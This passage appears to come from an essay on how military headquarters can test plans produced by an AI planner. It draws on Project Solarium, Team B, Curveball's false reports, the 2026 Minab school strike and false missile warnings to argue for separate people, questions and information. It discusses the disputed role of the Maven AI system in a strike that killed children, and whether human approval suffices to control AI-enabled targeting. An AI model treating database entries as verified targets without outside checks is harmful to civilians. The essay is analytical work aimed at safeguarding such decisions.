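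Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that statements of confidence would be better used to indicate how far an estimate might move if new information arrived. A commander could ask this of whoever wrote each river plan. An officer might say that the bridge is 80 per cent likely to hold, and that an inspection could move his estimate to nearly zero or nearly 100. The commander then knows that the inspection is worth a patrol. He could not learn this from a bare "80 per cent" or from an average of several officers' figures.

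### What the arrangements cost

Few headquarters could afford the full versions.

| | People | Time | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solarium | 21 on the teams; Kennan recalled 50 to 100 involved in all | About six weeks | Secret briefings from across the government |
| Team B | Three panels of outside experts | About four months | A classified library and appointments with officials |
| Abbottabad review | A few analysts | Days | A file that very few officials could see |

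Solarium's teams alone used about 126 person-weeks (21 × 6), or almost two and a half years of one person's work. A division with three days to take a town can spare perhaps three officers for half a day. The Abbottabad review is closest to that scale. It took less work because the reviewers judged an existing case instead of building a new one, but this meant they began from a file other people had assembled.

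### A different problem statement

The easiest part of Solarium for a headquarters to copy is its use of separate questions. The staff could work on seizing the town while two or three officers work out how the division can get its neighbour's column past the river if the town holds out. Those officers would probably look at other roads. A different question can lead to a different plan without anyone having to argue for something he doesn't believe.

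A separate question can expose bad data that every team shares. Suppose the chief of staff tells the rival team to assume that the highway bridge is unusable. The officers don't know about the flood and still trust the database, but they write a plan that brings fuel across by ferry. The difference between the two plans shows the commander how heavily the first one depends on the bridge, which gives him a reason to have it inspected.

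A plan rests on dozens of assumptions, however, and somebody has to pick one. A sensible rule is to choose from those that would ruin the plan if they were wrong and that nobody has checked recently. Officers who have read the original order should list the assumptions. The commander also has to remember that he assigned the rival plan's premise, so its use of a ferry is no evidence that the bridge is down. Team A's optimism was likewise no evidence that time favoured the West.

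Solarium's teams never swapped questions, so nobody can say how much of their disagreement came from the questions and how much from the people. A headquarters could find out in an exercise by having each team work on the other's question for an hour. The variety comes from the questions if the teams' answers change after the swap, and from the people if each team repeats its earlier ideas.

### Members from outside

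An outsider is most useful when his training or experience would lead him to make different mistakes from the staff's. The Solarium teams mixed diplomats, academics and officers from several services. A division has less choice, but it could borrow an air force logistician, a naval officer who knows ferries, or an officer from an ally. The allied officer may add most where the shared weakness is doctrine, because a planner from an army with another tradition might question the need to look for the enemy's centre of gravity.

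The commander should choose people for what they know, before he learns what they think of the AI planner's option, and should avoid a group who all lean the same way, as Team B's members did. If he wants known sceptics, he can include one who thinks the plan too bold and another who thinks it too timid. Their verdicts will still be predictable, but they will look for mistakes in both directions, which Team B did not.

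The usual obstacle to using outsiders is access. An allied officer may not be allowed to see some of the intelligence, and an officer borrowed from elsewhere needs time to learn the situation. If only a few hours are available, an outsider will probably contribute more by questioning a plan than by writing one. An officer who hasn't seen the common briefing can't copy its mistakes, but he will make errors that the briefing would have prevented.

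### A separate reporting line

Solarium's teams briefed Eisenhower themselves, and Leiter gave Obama the reviewers' low figures in person. If the reports had first gone through the officials responsible for the existing view, those officials could have softened them. Eisenhower still asked for a merged policy, which shows the pressure to produce one answer even when the president has asked for three.

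In a division, the chief of staff usually oversees both the AI planner's output and the officers who write the rival option. He may also write their performance reports. A commander can reduce the pressure this puts on them by hearing from them directly for ten minutes before the staff compares the plans, and by having someone other than the chief of staff assess their work. This needs no extra officers, but it takes some of the commander's time and may annoy his chief of staff.

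The separate line should report disagreements in full. In Project Solarium, the National Security Council staff summarised three long reports, but members of each team checked the summaries before they were used. If a headquarters has AI condense the rival plan into a slide, the people who wrote the plan should likewise be able to check the slide before it is used.

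## Separate information: Iraq's weapons, the Minab strike and missile warning

The Solarium teams and the Abbottabad reviewers read much the same intelligence as everyone else. Fresh readers can catch a bad inference in a shared file, but they will rarely catch a false fact, because they have nothing that contradicts it. In 2002 several American agencies and allied services were assessing Iraq's weapons, but one man supplied nearly all the evidence for one of the most alarming claims.

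### A hundred reports from one man

That October the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint judgement for policymakers. In it they expressed high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons and described mobile plants for making them. In earlier estimates they had said only that Iraq could have such weapons. Investigators who searched the country after the invasion found no stockpiles and no mobile programme. The president appointed a commission to explain the mistake. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of its 2005 report, traces the claim about mobile plants mainly to an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball.

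The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reports that Germany's intelligence service handled Curveball, questioning him and passing the results to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Between January 2000 and September 2001, the DIA's human intelligence branch sent other agencies almost 100 reports from him about mobile plants. The branch saw itself as a "conduit" and did not try to vet him. It left that to the analysts, who could judge whether his story was consistent and technically plausible but not whether he had seen what he described.

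Three other people seemed to support him, each with one report. The first, another asylum seeker, later took back his statement. The second came through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. The DIA declared him a fabricator in May 2002 but never recalled his report, and analysts began using it again that July. The third described fermentation units on trucks and railway cars.

The Estimate cited "multiple sensitive sources", which was literally true, but readers could not tell that nearly all the reports came from one man. The commission found the same problem in the president's daily briefing, where a "daily drumbeat" of reports on one topic could seem to confirm one another even if they came from the same source.

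Insiders misjudged the evidence too. In the autumn of 2002 a representative of the service handling Curveball told a CIA division chief that the source might be a fabricator. The division chief passed this on but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed that other reporting supported the case. In December one of his subordinates argued at a CIA meeting against relying on Curveball. The official who had called the meeting sided with the analyst who knew the reports best, although knowing what Curveball had said did not help her find out whether it was true. Participants disagree about how far up the CIA the doubts went, but the commission found no evidence that they reached Secretary of State Colin Powell, who used the claims at the United Nations in February 2003.

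### Confirmation that led back to Curveball

After the December meeting, the same official listed the reasons for trusting Curveball. One was that American contractors had confirmed or replicated the design he described, with the note "it works". At best, this showed that such a plant was possible, and it may not have shown even that. *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006) reports the arms control expert Milton Leitenberg's conclusion that nobody had built a replica and only drawings existed.

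The list also included technical intelligence that had confirmed some of the facilities Curveball described. The sceptic at the meeting had already objected that this proved only that Curveball had been there. The list included the support of allied services too, although at least one of them was receiving reports from Curveball himself.

In 2003 coalition forces found two trailers in Iraq, which the CIA called probable mobile biological weapons plants. Curveball identified components in photographs of the trailers that resembled those he had described. The agency treated the trailers as support for his account even though he was helping to identify them. Investigators later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly built to produce hydrogen.

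Some of the evidence did come from elsewhere. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that imagery of one site showed a wall across the path that Curveball's trailers supposedly used. American analysts set this aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. In a memorandum, the CIA likewise took years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors as a sign that the plants were "well hidden". The analysts had independent information, but it couldn't change their minds because they could explain any result as Iraqi deception.

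The CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004, and he could not explain the wall. By then the agency also had travel records that placed him outside Iraq when he claimed to have witnessed an accident at a plant. It recalled his reports that May.

The commission criticised the analysts for letting a reasonable suspicion harden until they demanded proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. It did not fault them for suspecting Iraq, which had hidden a large weapons programme before 1991, and it found no evidence that political pressure had changed their judgements.

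### What a second report is worth

Some arithmetic shows why the number of reports was so misleading. In the river example, the staff thinks there is one chance in five that the enemy has tanks in the woods beyond the crossing, or odds of 1 to 4. A drone crew then reports tanks. Such crews report tanks 80 per cent of the time when tanks are there and 10 per cent of the time when they aren't. The report therefore multiplies the odds by 8 (80 ÷ 10), raising them to 2 to 1, or a 67 per cent chance.

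A second crew also reports tanks. This multiplies the odds again, by

P(second report | tanks, first report) / P(second report | no tanks, first report).

As with the Abbottabad estimates, a second report adds information only if it rests on separate evidence. A report of tanks from an equally reliable crew that looked for itself multiplies the odds by 8 again. A crew that copied the first crew's entry would have reported tanks whether or not any were there, so both probabilities are 1, the multiplier is 1, and the odds stay the same.

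Many real cases fall in between. If the second crew copies with probability *c* and otherwise looks for itself, the multiplier is

(*c* + 0.8(1 − *c*)) / (*c* + 0.1(1 − *c*)).

| Chance that the second crew copies | Second report multiplies the odds by | Chance of tanks after both reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 94% |
| 25% | 2.6 | 84% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 77% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 68% |
| 100% | 1 | 67% |

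A second report loses much of its value if whoever wrote it copies even occasionally. When a staff counts such reports as separate, the error grows quickly with the number of reports. A hundred independent reports that each multiplied the odds by only 1.1 would together multiply them by almost 14,000. But a man who can invent one report about mobile plants can invent ninety-nine more, so the later reports add evidence only if a liar would have had trouble keeping the story consistent.

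But if the second crew reports no tanks, it can't have copied the first and must have looked for itself. Its report multiplies the odds of tanks by 0.2/0.9, so the chance of tanks falls from 67 to 31 per cent, even if crews usually copy. A contradiction from a partly dependent source therefore deserves as much weight as one from an independent source.

In April 2002, one of the services that received Curveball's reports told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of what he said, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. It continued to support his reporting officially, but that support added little because it was based on the same man's claims. The doubts should have counted for much more.

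### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian officials put the toll at 175.

The US government has published no final account of the Minab strike. President Trump at first blamed Iran. Two officials told The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) that the military had found in a preliminary inquiry that the United States was responsible, and NPR later confirmed this, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). In October, Pentagon officials planned to hold the full report until after the November elections, while a spokesman said the investigation was continuing (Bloomberg, republished in The Straits Times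 as *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). The Pentagon had not named the causes by 22 November, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian summary of an article in The Atlantic. The account below therefore relies on anonymous officials, most of whom spoke to Bloomberg about an unpublished inquiry.

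The basic error, in their account, was an old database entry. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed the site as an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps facility. Satellite images from years before the strike showed walls, separate entrances and a playground. An intelligence analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

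The Pentagon has teams that map civilian surroundings and look for less dangerous ways to strike, but it had cut their numbers, and no one from these teams reviewed the site. The staff were also in a hurry, because US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which summarises Bloomberg's report, says the Maven Smart System had helped reduce the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes.

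The role of AI is disputed. Investigators reportedly listed over-reliance on it as one of several causes, because some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The reporting does not establish that software chose the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that people make the final targeting decisions.

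*US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) relays a CNN report that complicates the charge of over-reliance. According to CNN, the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts about old intelligence, and officials ignored them for "expediency". If so, people overrode a correct software warning, which is the opposite of automation bias. This account and the charge of over-reliance could both be true if the alerts appeared in one system while other staff relied on Maven. The full report might settle this.

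On the separate legal question, a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime. The White House rejected the mission's work.

Whatever role AI played, more reviewers would have made little difference if they had looked the site up in the same database. The 2019 note, the satellite images and the open internet had information that could have corrected the database. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes a school website with dozens of photographs of the pupils, and a local business listing, so someone without access to any classified system could have found the school.

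Palantir has since added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found anomalies. The tools should help when two entries conflict, but they will need outside information to catch an outdated entry that is consistent with the rest of the database.

The Minab strike was a targeting error, and targeting is different work from writing courses of action. But planners use Maven too, and an officer who treats a site as a barracks because the database lists it as one could build an alternative around the same mistake.

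### Two kinds of missile sensor

American missile warning relies on separate information even though it has to work within minutes. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust soon after launch. Ground radars detect radio waves that bounce off the missile once it rises above their horizon. Specialists call this dual phenomenology, because the two kinds of sensor respond to different physical effects. Sunlight that causes a false alarm on a satellite, for example, won't show up on radar.

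A 1980 report for the U.S. Senate lists the main parts of the system, including PAVE PAWS, a radar that watched for missiles from submarines, and computers at the sensor sites. Warnings went to four command posts: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Pentagon and a reserve post in Maryland.

On 9 November 1979, warning displays showed a large Soviet attack because data from a test scenario had entered NORAD's live system. Officers contacted the sensor sites, found that neither the satellites nor the radars had detected any missiles, and judged the alarm false within minutes. On 3 June 1980, and again three days later, a failed chip put false missile counts into the messages NORAD sent to other command posts, although the sensors had detected no missiles.

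The check worked, but the military had already reacted. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reported in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* in 1981 that the false messages had put nuclear retaliatory forces on alert. In 1985 GAO told Congress that the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". It traced the false warnings to a 46-cent chip and lax test procedures, and said fixing these problems had cost more than $16 million.

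In each case the fault was in the equipment that carried and displayed the warnings. The sensors were independent of one another, but their readings passed through shared computers. In a hypothetical example, if each of two types of sensor gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and the alarms are unrelated, both will give one on the same day about once in a million days. If a shared computer also falsely shows both kinds of alarm on one day in 10,000, double false alarms rise to about 101 in a million days. Because the computer causes 100 of them, better sensors would hardly change the total.

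Officers caught the errors by checking the sensors that fed the shared equipment. In June 1980 another clue was that SAC's screens showed missiles when NORAD's did not. In 1986 the auditors found that the four command posts still did not process and display warning data identically, according to a summary on The IT Law Wiki. Identical displays would help officers in different places understand one another, but a fault in shared software could then show the same false attack at all four command posts.

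A military plan is harder to check than a missile launch, which both heat sensors and radar can detect. Those sensors can't show whether an enemy commander intends to hold a town or whether its mayor will cooperate. A staff may have only a few human sources on such questions, and its best option is to find out how many of them are really separate.

### Giving a rival team its own facts

The quickest improvement is to let the rival team read the original reports behind the fused picture, the single display that combines them. The team then traces each fact its plan depends on back to the person or sensor that observed it. The map, the convoy schedule and the AI planner's output might all show the bridge as passable because of one inspection made before the flood. Tracing the reports would show the team that there was only one inspection and how old it was.

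This requires reports to identify their source, at least by a code. The DIA issued a notice that the exile group's source was a fabricator but did not attach it to his original report. Analysts had to remember the notice and recognise the report as his, which was not always obvious from the text.

The team also needs to make its own requests for new information, because old reports don't contain what nobody has observed. It might ask for a drone flight over the woods, an engineer at the bridge or a call to a local official. The Minab case suggests that some of the most useful requests don't need aircraft, since ten minutes on the open internet could have raised doubts about the target. However, a search from an ordinary computer might also reveal which places the headquarters is interested in.

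Before the answer arrives, the team should write down which result would change its plan. The Iraq analysts treated a failed search as a sign of good hiding. If they had agreed beforehand how many empty sites would count as evidence against the mobile plants, they would have found it harder to explain each one away. The commander should also reserve a few drone flights for the team, because a staff that controls all the drones will tend to use them to fill in details of its preferred plan.

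An ally's intelligence is the third possible source. An ally may have its own satellites and agents and a longer history in the region. But the team should ask how the ally knows something before counting its view as a second report, since the CIA was reassured by allied services that were also relying on Curveball. If the ally is reluctant to answer, the team can ask a narrower question, such as whether it has any information that didn't come from the United States or from a source both countries use.

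Shared software can also make an ally's information less separate. Five people told The Washington Post that the Israeli and American militaries were both using Maven in the war with Iran (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). They did not say that the two militaries had the same data, and the same program can run on different data. Still, an officer who asks an ally for a second opinion should check that the answer won't come from data his own side supplied.

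### Decoys in a shared feed

The errors described so far were honest mistakes or one man's lies, but an enemy can also plant them. If the enemy parks inflatable tanks in the woods and a drone films them, the images reach the AI planner, the officers writing the rival option and the umpire who tests both plans.

The tank example can include this. The staff still starts by putting the chance that real tanks are there at 20 per cent. If there are none, there is now a 20 per cent chance that the enemy has put out decoys, which fool every camera but not radar. The radar is as reliable as the cameras were.

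| Reports of tanks from | Chance of tanks, ignoring decoys | Chance of tanks, allowing for decoys |
|---|---|---|
| One camera | 67% | 42% |
| Two cameras | 94% | 43% |
| A camera and a radar | 94% | 85% |

The second camera raises the estimate by only about two points, because a decoy that fooled the first would fool it as well. The radar roughly doubles the estimate. An enemy who knows this can fit his decoys with heaters and metal reflectors, but each one takes money and time, and he has to get all of them right.

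False human reports can spread in the same way. The CIA concluded that the Iraqi National Congress was directing one source, who described a possible new nuclear site. The Estimate included his report, which had a negligible effect on the overall assessments. Curveball did far more damage, but the CIA found no evidence that anyone was directing him and suspected that he simply wanted asylum. Looking for enemy agents is therefore not enough to protect a headquarters from false reports.

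Too much suspicion can also do harm. The Iraq analysts knew that Iraq used deception, which gave them a reason to dismiss the wall. An officer who suspects decoys should be able to name an observation that would settle the question, such as tracks in the mud or a radar return. If he can't, he can use his suspicion to dismiss any evidence against what he already believes.

### Time, secrecy and bandwidth

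Separate information is harder to provide than separate people. Checking each of the 1,000 targets in the first day of the Iran war for 15 minutes would have taken 250 hours of work, or about 31 people on eight-hour shifts. Central Command could surely have found 31 people, but they would have needed access to information beyond the main database. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval alone may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). An approver who has only seconds per target and sees only its database entry can do little more than confirm that the entry exists.

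A division planning a river crossing has fewer facts to check. Its rival team could spend its few hours checking the three or four that matter most, use the common picture for everything else, and accept that it might repeat that picture's errors.

Secrecy is harder to overcome. Original reports reveal more about agents and sensors than a fused picture does, so fewer officers may read them. The CIA did not show analysts at other agencies its messages about the difficulty of handling Curveball, although they were using his reports. A workable compromise is to let one cleared officer read the originals and tell the team how many separate sources support each claim, how recent they are and whether anyone has doubted them, without revealing who the sources are. The team then depends on that officer's judgement, so he shouldn't be the one who prepared the fused picture.

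Bandwidth matters most for a headquarters near the front, where the enemy may be jamming the link. An hour of drone video, at an illustrative 5 megabits a second, would take five hours to send over a 1-megabit-a-second link. A 5-megabyte still photograph would take 40 seconds. The fused picture needs much less bandwidth, which is one reason commanders like it. The rival team could ask for a few stills of the bridge and the woods, with the time and place of each, instead of the video.

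The rival team also needs a way to reach the people who made the observations. In 1979 officers could call the sensor sites because those sites had their own computers and crews. A radio call to the engineers at the river needs very little bandwidth, but the team can make it only if the headquarters still has engineers there and the team is allowed to call them.
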